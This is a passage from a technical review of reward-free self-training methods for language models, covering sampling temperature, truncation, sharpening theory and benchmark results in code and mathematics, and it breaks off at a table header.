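The term −log K, which falls as the student moves probability into the kept set, produces what Zhang and colleagues call support compression. With top-p 0.8 and T = 1, the term starts at 0.11 at the example lock and 0.22 at the fork. The training step lowers each discarded token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so these decreases get smaller as the discarded tokens lose probability, but they never stop.

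The term with H reshapes the distribution within the kept set. H is the Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

with α = 1/T. When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so the loss falls as the entropy rises, and the kept tokens become more equal. When T is below 1, they become less equal. At a lock where only one token survives, the entropy is zero and there is nothing to reshape. At a fork, heating can even out the good tokens without bringing back the discarded ones.

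The KL term holds the student close to the starting model's relative probabilities for the kept tokens. Without it, a temperature above 1 would eventually make those tokens equally likely. If only the three good tokens remain at the fork and T is 1.6, the two effects balance when the tokens' probabilities are 36%, 36% and 28%.

The terms in this decomposition add up to the usual likelihood loss, which is lowest when the student copies q exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude from it that SSD is more than imitation. SSD differs from plain self-imitation in that q is no longer the model's own distribution.

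### A simulation with one fork and three locks

The Apple group tested the account on a toy process with 16 tokens, where they could calculate every probability exactly. To succeed, a run must get through an opening choice, one fork and three locks, and any wrong token makes it fail. The right token initially has a 75% probability at each lock but is only the second most likely at the fork. The generator sampled at a temperature of 0.9 with top-p 0.85, and the student copied the resulting distribution.

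At the locks, the student gave the right token a probability of 94.8% and one other token 5.2%. At the fork, it kept five tokens. With top-p 0.8 at test time, the starting model succeeded in at most 8.3% of runs, at a temperature of 0.64, and the student in up to 13.8%, at 2.09. Training had made the locks reliable even at a much higher temperature, which spread probability more evenly over the options at the fork.

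The student's best temperature, 2.09, is the highest at which top-p 0.8 still discards the competing token at a lock. At that temperature, the right token holds 80.0% of the probability, just enough to reach the cutoff. The improvement therefore relies on truncating twice, once when generating the training data and once at test time.

Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After SSD, the model's top-ranked tokens held more of the probability, and raising the test temperature let more tokens survive truncation than it did in the starting model. These measurements don't show that the extra options at forks produced the additional correct programs.

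### Can better sampling do the same without training?

Tuning the starting model's temperature at test time gave worse results than SSD. The two might have performed equally well if SSD only changed which tokens the model samples. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on Qwen3-30B-Instruct before SSD, and pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The best temperature was 11.8 points behind SSD overall, and 19.4 points behind on hard problems with five attempts. The overall gap was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

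They also explain the gap mathematically. Temperature, top-k and top-p, applied in any order, always keep the top-ranked tokens and scale the differences between their logits by one common factor. These rules can't keep a good token while dropping a bad one ranked above it, and they can't flatten the distribution at forks while sharpening it at locks. Training can do both because it changes the probabilities the rules operate on.

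But this argument doesn't fully explain the result. A student that copied its training data exactly would be equivalent to the starting model with two rounds of sampling rules applied, first the training settings and then the test settings. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the temperature was 1.6 in the first round and 0.9 in the second, with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 in both. The next table shows the effect of both rounds on the example lock and fork, leaving out top-k for simplicity.

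| Sampling rules, all with top-p 0.8 | Lock: right token | Fork: three good tokens | Fork: all bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.6 (training data) | 77% | 24%, 24%, 18% | 34% |
| Temperature 1.6, then 0.9 (exact student at test time) | 100% | 32%, 32%, 24% | 12% |
| Temperature 1.44, one round | 85% | 26%, 26%, 20% | 27% |
| Temperature 0.7, one round (starting model's recommended setting) | 100% | 39%, 39%, 22% | 0% |

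The training data are worse than the starting model's unmodified samples at both positions, because heating comes before truncation and lets bad tokens into the kept set. The second round removes most of them. Temperatures of 1.6 and then 0.9 combine to 1.44, but a single round at 1.44 leaves far more bad tokens, so the improvement depends on truncating twice.

But a program could apply both rounds directly to the starting model's probabilities, with no training. Zhang and colleagues compared SSD only with single-round sampling, so it is unclear how much of the 11.8-point gap requires a change in the model's parameters. The last row of the table also shows that, at its recommended settings, the starting model already picks the right token at this lock every time and never picks a bad one at the fork. The exact student spreads its choices more evenly but picks some bad tokens. Real distributions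 have other shapes, and the comparison could easily go the other way. The lock-and-fork account shows how a gain is possible, but it does not predict one as large as 12 points.

### Training on near-gibberish

The Apple group also tested whether the sampled programs had to be any good. They had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write its training data at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Some began as sensible Python but turned into a jumble of languages after a dozen lines. The researchers trained on all of the outputs as before.

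The best resulting model scored 48.1% on pass@1, up from 42.4%, and 64.0% on pass@5, up from 53.5%. Luck probably inflated these scores somewhat, because they come from the best of 100 combinations of training checkpoint and test temperature. However, 62 of the 100 combinations beat the starting model, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky choice. All tests used top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Performance fell below the starting model's once the test temperature reached 1.3.

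The result is strong evidence against the idea that SSD works mainly by training the model on good programs. It does not prove that the model learned anything from the gibberish, since about 37% of the outputs contained code, and some of that code may have been correct. Training only on the outputs without code would be a better test.

The training's contribution is also unclear. Without truncation in the training data, a student that copied its data exactly would behave at a temperature of 0.9 just like the starting model at 1.8 with the same test-time truncation. The temperature sweep on the starting model used its recommended top-p of 0.8, not 0.95, so it does not show whether that model would have reached 48% at 1.8 without any training. If it would not have, the gain must come from the student's failure to copy its data exactly, which the theory does little to explain.

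The stress test gained less than half as much as the main recipe, which suggests that truncation during data generation matters. But the two also differ in sampling temperature, 2 against 1.6. A separate search with shorter training runs also suggests that truncation matters, since its best run with truncated training data reached 49.7%, above every run without truncation.

### Does sampling have to be colder than training?

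Truncation explains most of the apparent conflict between SSD and Li and colleagues' original warning against hot sampling. Five of the six Apple models sampled at a temperature above the training temperature, but the earlier analysis assumed that every token stays available, and its experiments compared only sampling at or below the training temperature.

With truncation, sampling at a higher temperature can still make a model more certain. For example, the right token at a lock might have a probability of 99%, with ten others sharing the remaining 1%. A temperature of 1.6 lowers the right token to 88%, but top-p 0.8 then discards all the others, so the training data contain only the right token. If the right token starts at 90% instead, the same settings keep five wrong tokens and lower the right one to 77%. Comparing the two temperatures is therefore not enough to predict the direction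 of the training signal, which also depends on truncation and the shape of the distribution.

Truncated training data can't explain the results of the stress test or GPT-OSS-20B, because neither used truncation to generate training data. Both used it at test time, when it could remove the bad tokens that training on high-temperature samples had made more likely. In the long high-temperature run on code that ended badly, Li and colleagues used no truncation at either stage. They also refreshed the data, so each round made an already hotter model hotter still. An SSD student that perfectly fits its fixed generator ends up only one step hotter than the starting model.

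### Evidence from other groups

The hot run on code is also the closest outside comparison with SSD, because it used one of the same models and training problems from the same collection, rStar-Coder. It gained just over one point early on, well short of SSD's 5.8-point lead over the best untrained setting for that model. The lack of truncation could explain the difference, but so could its learning rate, which was five times lower, or the different mix of test problems.

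*Self-Verified Distillation*, a Stanford paper, is the most direct challenge to SSD. It trained Qwen3-4B on the model's own unfiltered code solutions, and the model then did worse on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. Filtering the solutions with the model's own checks turned the loss into a gain. The experiment used a temperature of 0.8 with top-p 0.95, which is colder than Apple's setting for Qwen instruct models and discards fewer tokens, and its peak learning rate was four times higher. Because of these differences, the result does not refute SSD, but it does show that training on unfiltered solutions can fail under settings that look ordinary.

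In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) used SSD as a comparison method for coding agents, which work through a software task in many steps. However, they sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, which removes both changes that are supposed to make SSD work. Their comparison is therefore not evidence for or against the Apple recipe.

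*The Verifier is the Curriculum (2026)* reports that the gain from filtered self-training is roughly proportional to the share of correct programs among those that pass the filter, so a half-correct set yields about half the gain of a fully correct one. By that rule, the stress test should have produced very little gain. The two results are compatible if self-training on code can improve a model in two ways, by selecting correct programs and by reshaping the token probabilities. Nobody has yet measured both effects in one experiment with the same model and sampling settings.

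## How much mathematical reasoning improves, and where gains fail

Most of the evidence that sampling at a lower temperature improves mathematical reasoning comes from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Li and colleagues later tested their revised method, SePT, on nine starting models. It clearly beat well-chosen sampling settings for only two, both Qwen2.5 base models.

### Nine models and a tuned baseline

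The nine models have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi families. Some are base models, which have only been pretrained, and others are instruct models. The main training set is DeepScaleR, about 40,300 mathematics problems used without their answers. The test combines six benchmarks: MATH-500, OlympiadBench (673 olympiad problems), Minerva (272 university-level questions), the 2023 AMC (40 competition problems), and the 2024 and 2025 AIME (30 problems each). Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers to every question and averaged pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 over the six benchmarks into one score.

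If a trained model beats the starting model only at a temperature of 1, a user might get the same improvement by changing the starting model's temperature. Li and colleagues therefore tested each starting model at several temperatures and used the temperature with the highest average score for the baseline. They tested the trained models at a temperature of 1.

| Starting model | Untrained, temperature 1 | Untrained, best temperature | After self-training | Gain over best temperature |
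|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | +11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 44.1 | 50.7 | +6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 18.0 | 19.5 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.9 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.6 | 54.9 | 55.8 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | 43.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 53.6 | 54.1 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 | +0.4 |
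| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.9 | 38.9 | 37.8 | −1.2 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatches between the scores and the gains.)

All nine models improve by 2.5 to 16.8 points over their scores at a temperature of 1. Most of that gain disappears when the baseline's temperature is tuned. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, gains 9.2 points, but a lower temperature alone accounts for 8.3 of them. For all but the top two models, the interval around the remaining gain includes zero.

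A few answers can also shift the average noticeably, because every benchmark has the same weight. The AMC and AIME sets contain 100 of the 1,545 questions but make up half of the score. At its best temperature, the untrained DeepSeek-Math-7B solved no 2025 AIME problems. After training, it produced five correct answers in 960 attempts, each to a different problem. This raised its pass@32 on that benchmark from 0 to 16.7% and its average score by 1.2 points, three times its total gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell almost entirely because of the 2024 AIME, where it solved four fewer problems within 32 attempts. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 went from 48.9% to 49.2%. Both models' overall results look like no change.

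Repeat runs lower the estimated gains slightly. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct six times, and in both cases the headline result came from the best run. The average gains are 10.5 points for Qwen and 0.8 for DeepSeek, compared with headline gains of 11.4 and 1.2. All six DeepSeek runs beat the baseline, which may reflect a small real effect, but the baseline was measured only once, so a score that was low by chance would inflate all six gains.

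The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B holds on the larger benchmarks, where pass@1 rose from 50.2% to 77.2% on MATH-500, from 16.5% to 39.6% on OlympiadBench and from 10.6% to 35.5% on Minerva. On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose only from 12.1% to 14.0%, and pass@8 fell from 35.6% to 33.2%.

These two models have a lot to gain from becoming more consistent because, at a temperature of 1, both solve more than half of the problems within 32 attempts but only about one in nine on a single attempt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has less to gain because it already solves 36% on a single attempt, and lowering its temperature adds only a point. The Llama and DeepSeek base models also have less to gain because they solve only about a quarter of the problems even with 32 attempts. Qwen3-8B-Base looked like a good candidate but fits this explanation less well. Training raised its pass@1 from 35.9% to 40.9%, which is useful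 to someone who needs one answer per question, but its pass@32 fell from 69.9% to 67.3% and the average hardly changed.

### Comparisons with GRPO and entropy minimisation

In the 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues described their method as comparable to GRPO, which learns from an answer key. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, self-training averaged 36.0% pass@1 and GRPO averaged 33.5%, but GRPO scored higher with eight or more attempts. The revision compares the two methods on three models and two sets of training questions, DeepScaleR and the mathematics part of OpenThoughts.

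| Starting model | Untrained, best temperature | DeepScaleR: self-training | DeepScaleR: GRPO | OpenThoughts: self-training | OpenThoughts: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 55.2 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 32.7 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.9 | 37.8 | 41.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 |

With DeepScaleR, GRPO leads for all three models. With OpenThoughts, the methods are close, mostly because GRPO does worse there. Self-training beats GRPO on Llama in that setting, but both trained versions score below the untrained model.

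The earlier tie probably arose largely because GRPO was undertrained. In the 2025 version, both methods used the same learning rate and went through the questions once. In the revision, GRPO has a learning rate five times higher and both methods go through the questions three times. GRPO's mean pass@1 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is now 43.8%, up more than ten points, while self-training rose from 36.0% to 39.5%. The two versions use different AMC questions, so these changes are approximate.

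The answer key seems to help most on hard problems. GRPO's pass@1 on MATH-500 is 80.9%, against 77.2% for self-training, but on the 2024 AIME it is 24.6% against 14.0%. Li and colleagues estimate that each round of GRPO takes about nine times as much computation as a round of self-training for this model, and they did not compare the methods with equal computation. Neither method noticeably harmed general ability. On five tests of it, the starting model averaged 34.9, the self-trained model 35.0 and the GRPO model 35.2.

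Entropy minimisation is a closer comparison because, like self-training, it needs no answers. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 51.3, against 55.0 for self-training. Almost all of the difference is on the first attempt, where entropy minimisation scored 29.9% and self-training 39.5%. With 32 attempts, their scores differ by less than a point. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, entropy minimisation scored 32.5, just under the tuned baseline.

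This comparison changes both the loss and the sampling temperature. The entropy runs sampled at a temperature of 1 throughout, while self-training began at 0.6. When Li and colleagues applied both losses to identical text, pass@1 on MATH-500 was nearly the same. The lower sampling temperature may therefore matter more than the choice of loss.

### Other explanations for the gain

A model can score higher without reasoning any better. The grading program has to find a final answer, so it marks a sound solution wrong if the answer isn't stated clearly or the response is cut off at the length limit. Self-training made both failures rarer. On 1,024 training questions, with a sampling temperature of 0.3 before and after self-training, the share of responses with an extractable answer rose from 81% to 95%, and the share of correct responses rose from 37% to 49%.

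A rough calculation suggests that about half of this gain comes from presentation. If only extractable answers can count as correct, 46% of the starting model's extractable answers were right, compared with 52% after training. If the extra extractable answers had been right 46% of the time and nothing else had changed, the overall share of correct responses would have risen to about 44%. The true contribution of presentation is probably smaller, because models tend to ramble on questions they can't solve.

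The length limit can't explain the whole gain either. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at its best temperature, reached the limit in about 17.5% of attempts. Even if every one of those attempts had gone on to reach the right answer, its pass@1 on MATH-500 would have been about 68%, well below 77.2%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the length limit explained the loop's lead, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a control trained on responses from a frozen generator. The control hit the limit in 410 of 4,000 attempts, and the loop hit it in 8. When the researchers let every unfinished answer continue to twice the original limit, the control gained a net 18 correct answers and the loop gained none, which reduced the loop's lead from 9.8 points to 9.4. However, 188 of the control's answers were still unfinished.

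Overlap between training and test questions is less of a problem here than in ordinary fine-tuning because the training set contains no reference answers. The model still practises on the questions, though. Li and colleagues found matches in DeepScaleR for 84 test questions, 67 of them in MATH-500. OpenThoughts had matches for only three, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored just as well after training on it. In a separate DeepScaleR run, the trained model's pass@1 was 66.6% on the 67 matched MATH-500 questions and 64.8% on the other 433, so the overlap made little difference.

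None of this rules out that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. The 2025 AIME partly addresses this concern because it took place after Qwen2.5-Math-7B was released. Pass@1 rose from 5.9% to 11.7% there, though the exam has only 30 problems.

Checkpoint selection is a more serious problem, because it uses labelled answers in a method meant to work without them. Li and colleagues saved the model at intervals during training and reported the version with the highest average score on the six benchmarks. They chose the baseline's temperature by the same score, so the trained model and the baseline both benefit, though not necessarily by the same amount. Someone with only unlabelled questions could not choose a checkpoint or a temperature this way.

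Two sets of runs avoid picking a checkpoint this way. In one, Li and colleagues removed every DeepScaleR question that might overlap with the tests and reported the final model's score, which was about 55.2, almost the same as the headline run's. They reconstructed that score from rounded logs and have only part of the temperature schedule, so it is not an exact replication. The other runs had stopping points fixed in advance. Their pass@1 on MATH-500 was 65.0% after 300 rounds and 67.1% after 900. Both are far above the tuned baseline of 50.2% but at least ten points below the headline 77.2%. The set-ups differ in other ways, so checkpoint selection may not explain the gap.

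The large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore looks real, though its exact size is uncertain. For models that gained about a point, selection alone could explain the improvement.

### What related methods add to the loop

Several related methods each change one part of the loop, which helps to show what the bare version lacks. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single unfiltered response but trains mostly on its opening, sometimes as few as eight tokens. Its method, Unsupervised Prefix Fine-Tuning (UPFT), adds an instruction to give only the first step. It also trains on complete responses to a small share of the questions, so that the model can still finish an answer.

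UPFT matched a method that samples 16 answers per question and uses the answer key to pick a correct one, while cutting training time by 75% and the amount of sampling by 99%. In the tests, the model always picked the most likely token, so the gains can't come from a lower temperature alone.

Ji and colleagues chose to train on the openings of solutions because mistakes tend to come later. They cut off correct and incorrect solutions at various points and had the model finish each one 32 times. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached the right answer 85.7% of the time from the first four tokens of a correct solution and 86.1% of the time from the first four tokens of an incorrect one, so filtering would add little at that stage. This explains why unfiltered openings do no harm, but not why training on them helps. If the temperature and the prompt were the same in sampling and training, the updates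 would cancel on average, as they do for whole responses.

An experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that a model can learn from the rest of a response even when its final answer is wrong. They took 128 responses with correct answers, changed one digit in each final answer and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them for two steps. On new questions, this raised the probability of the text before the answer almost exactly as much as training on the correct versions did. Training only on the part containing the wrong answer did not produce this increase. Training on the full altered responses also made the wrong endings more probable. The experiment measured probability rather than accuracy, and the reasoning before each altered digit was sound, which is often not the case when a model gets an answer wrong on its own.

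*Self-Verified Distillation* adds a step in which the model judges its own solutions. The model writes eight solutions to each question and checks each one in three ways. It tries to infer the original question from the solution, looks for factual and logical errors, and judges whether the solution is correct. It runs each check five times and rejects the solution if any run fails.

Training on the solutions that passed the filter raised Qwen3-4B from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The average gain is 8.4 points; the 16.7 in the paper's abstract is the sum of the two gains. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter model 4.6. Qwen3-4B gained 4.9 points with a simpler filter based only on whether each solution was judged correct. Checkpoints were chosen using separate validation benchmarks,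 which avoids selection on the test scores but still requires some labelled answers.

Most of this gain is also available without training. When the untrained Qwen3-4B generated and checked several solutions to each test problem, it scored 68.0% and 45.3%, but this took up to 168 model calls per problem, compared with one for the trained model.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* replaces the model's judgement with an outside test, for code rather than mathematics. It trained Qwen3-4B on equal-sized sets of the model's own programs, together with some reference solutions. Training on programs that passed every test raised pass@1 on new problems from 20.4% to 25.5%. Training on programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, added 2.1 points. Training on programs selected only for valid syntax added nothing, but that set deliberately excluded every fully correct program, which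 makes it worse than the unfiltered data in the bare loop.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to the bare self-training loop. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video-game projects, and a lenient check accepted 887 of 888 of them. After the model trained on 67 accepted projects, most of them broken, 8.6% of its new projects launched cleanly, compared with 8.8% before. Training instead on 67 projects that had passed a strict launch test raised the rate to 13.6%. Nearly unfiltered self-training did not improve the launch rate here, even with reference projects in the training set.

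Filtering out correct solutions also did less harm than letting incorrect ones through. On the programming problems, hiding three quarters of the correct programs from the filter made no measurable difference as long as the training set stayed the same size. Replacing a quarter of the set with failing programs lowered performance by 1.6 points. This favours strict filters, such as the unanimous votes in *Self-Verified Distillation*, provided the model can generate enough solutions.

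Some versions of cue-conditioned self-distillation show the teacher a correct solution. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced two of these methods in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* and found weaker gains than the original papers reported.

The first, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), shows the teacher a successful attempt at a programming problem, along with any error messages. The original evaluation used the same problems for training and testing. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half and trained three models on one half. On the other half, SDPO lowered accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. SDPO did improve Qwen3-8B by 18.4 points on the problems it had trained on, even with new test cases, but this gain did not carry over to other programming problems.

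The second method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), gives the teacher a full reference solution to a math problem. The teacher also runs in Qwen3's thinking mode, while the student answers directly. Adhinarta and colleagues separated these two advantages by removing the solution or replacing it with one from a different problem, and by turning off the teacher's thinking. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three competitions.

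| What the teacher has | Student tested without thinking | Student tested with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.3 | 63.1 |
| Thinking and the right solution | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| Thinking and the wrong solution | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| Thinking and no solution | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| No thinking, the right solution | 19.5 | 64.6 |
| No thinking, no solution | 20.4 | 64.5 |

The student gains a lot only when the teacher thinks, and it gains the most when the teacher has no solution. Students of thinking teachers also write much longer answers and often emit a stray marker that normally ends a block of thinking, so they have apparently learned to think in a mode that is supposed to skip thinking.

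The last row is the closest to plain self-imitation, because the teacher has no solution or thinking mode that the student lacks. With thinking on at test time, that student scored 1.4 points above the untrained model, and the other versions all gained between 1.5 and 2.2 points. Adhinarta and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each method, and picking it could explain part of these small gains.

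## Whether the ability was already in the model

Apart from the questions, everything in the training data comes from the model itself. Li and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 that self-training brings out latent knowledge, meaning ability that the starting model has but does not reliably show in ordinary samples. On the strictest version of this view, training only sharpens the model, moving probability towards responses that were already likely. That would explain why models improve without a judge. It would also mean that better sampling could get the same results from the starting model, but the evidence for this is mixed.

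### The theory of sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the idea. Self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, so the paper treats self-improvement as a way to overcome limited computation. A model can quickly compute the probability of any given response, but finding its most likely response is much harder because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no fast general method is known. A model may therefore give a correct response a higher probability than any other and still rarely generate it.

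Let $y^*(x)$ be the starting model's most likely response to question x. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

The trained model gives $y^*$ a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of the questions. A probability above 50% is enough in practice, because picking the most likely token at every step then always produces $y^*$.

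Their simplest method samples N responses to each question, keeps the one with the highest probability and fine-tunes the model on it. The number of samples it needs depends on the coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If $y^*$ has a probability of 10% on every question, C is 10. If it has 50% on half of the questions and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501, so the questions on which $y^*$ is rare dominate. Huang and colleagues prove that the method produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model with a number of samples of order

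$$\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce and ρ is the accepted chance of failure. The proof assumes that one of those models can reproduce the distribution of the selected responses. They also prove a limit. In the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to C/ε². Such a method can't efficiently sharpen a model towards a response that the model almost never writes.

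The guarantee doesn't cover the basic loop, which never compares responses. It also concerns the most likely response, which may be wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether likely responses tend to be correct. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 samples often beat picking the most likely token at every step.

### One problem in detail

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues illustrated latent knowledge with a problem from MATH-500. It asks how many values the expression 2·3·4·5 + 1 can take with parentheses in different places. The answer is four: 121, 122, 126 and 144. Before self-training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed in all eight attempts. In the attempt they analysed, it never put the "+ 1" inside parentheses, so it got 121 every time and answered 1. The self-trained model listed nine placements and answered 4.

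They split both solutions into an opening and a remainder and computed the natural logarithm of the probability the starting model assigned to each part. It was −53 for the correct solution's opening and −55 for the wrong one's. After the wrong solution's opening, it was −61 for the correct remainder and −109 for the wrong one, so the starting model gave the correct remainder a far higher probability than the one it had actually written. Training widened the gap in log probability between the two openings from 2 to 46.

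But this compares only two texts. The starting model gave the whole correct solution a log probability of −102 (−53 for the opening and −49 for the rest), or a probability of about 5 in 10⁴⁵, so it would practically never write that exact text. How often it answers correctly depends on the total probability of all the texts that end in 4, and eight failures in a row suggest that this total was small. The correct text also came from the trained model, and a model trained on low-temperature samples tends to write text that the starting model rates as likely, whether it is right or wrong. Training lowered the log probability of the correct opening from −53 to −62, and the gap between the two openings widened because the other one fell further, to −108.

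Probabilities this small are a problem for the theory too. If the most likely solution to a problem had a log probability of −50, it would take about 5 × 10²¹ samples, on average, to see it once. Huang and colleagues have a relaxed version of the theory that accepts responses close to the most likely one and requires much less coverage.

### Sharpening without training

If the starting model's likeliest responses are its best ones, a program could look for them directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by sampling from the power distribution, in which each whole response has a probability proportional to

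$$\pi(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens the probability distribution for each token separately.

Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, so Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that improves a draft through repeated random changes. The program picks a position in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and then chooses between the old and new versions at random, favouring the likelier text. If the rewrite comes from the unmodified model and is half as likely as the text it would replace, the program accepts it one time in eight. Karan and Du report that the resulting single answers were about as accurate as those of a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate.

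This rewriting takes a lot of computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by concentrating the rewrites at a few positions where the next token is uncertain, since the power distribution differs from the starting model's mainly there. These positions resemble the forks in the Apple group's account of code.

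The result does not hold everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base with α = 4. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the method solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and less than the 11.1% from always picking the most likely token. On the 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always picking the most likely token. Across these problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. A search for likely responses can produce repetition because repetitive text is easy to predict and therefore likely.

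### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning provides another argument that the ability was already in the model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on the true answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have had another source.

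Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far training on one batch can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's current probability in either direction. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach, but the lower limit of 72% can stop it from falling further. Random pushes up and down therefore tend to raise the probability of such a token. Clipping gives the training a direction without any information about correctness, much as the temperature gap does in the basic loop, and it strengthens behaviour the model learned in pretraining.

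Other researchers disagree about what the random rewards bring out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination: the model saw the test problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers and looks for the layers of the network that recall them. In that search, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a real improvement in reasoning would produce the same pattern.

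Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a simpler objection: papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimate the starting model. They compare the published scores with those in official releases and standardised evaluations. In Li and colleagues' tests, just lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 30% to 50%.

When reward-free self-training raises a model's score, it could be drawing out a reasoning ability the model already had or test answers it memorised in pretraining. Most of the detailed experiments on self-training use the same model and the same benchmark, so this ambiguity applies to all of them.

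### Can the starting model catch up?

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the starting model should be able to find the same solutions with more attempts. It may even solve more problems than the trained model, because training can make rare solutions rarer. Suppose the starting model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.5%. The average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45.3%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 98% for the starting model and only 64% for the trained model.

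*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reports such a crossover. The tasks use a small programming language for transforming strings such as names, dates and email addresses. The model sees two input-output examples and has to write a program that also works on hidden ones. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to write these programs, went through two rounds of self-training. Unlike the basic loop, each round used a verifier to keep only the programs that worked on the hidden examples.

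| Tasks | Starting model, 8 attempts | Trained model, 8 attempts | Starting model, 64 attempts | Trained model, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts, the starting model scored higher than the trained model in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks. On the easy tasks, the starting model gained 22 points going from 8 to 64 attempts, while the trained model gained 8.5. Strozzi cautions that the verifier may partly explain this, since it reinforces only correct programs that the model can already find. The study is also small, with one model and 200 tasks of each kind.

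Crossovers don't always occur, even with a verifier. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested four models trained by reinforcement learning alongside their starting models on 1,060 new competition problems. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting models as the number of attempts grew. Neither of the two with 7 billion fell behind in up to 128 attempts; one stayed ahead throughout, and the other ended level.

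The best evidence on the basic loop is in the 2025 version of Li and colleagues' paper, which tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with up to 1,024 attempts per question at a temperature of 1. On average, the self-trained model still led at 1,024 attempts, which seems to count against pure sharpening, but the results on individual benchmarks show a different pattern.

| Benchmark | Questions | Starting model, pass@1024 | Self-trained model, pass@1024 | Where the starting model takes the lead for good |
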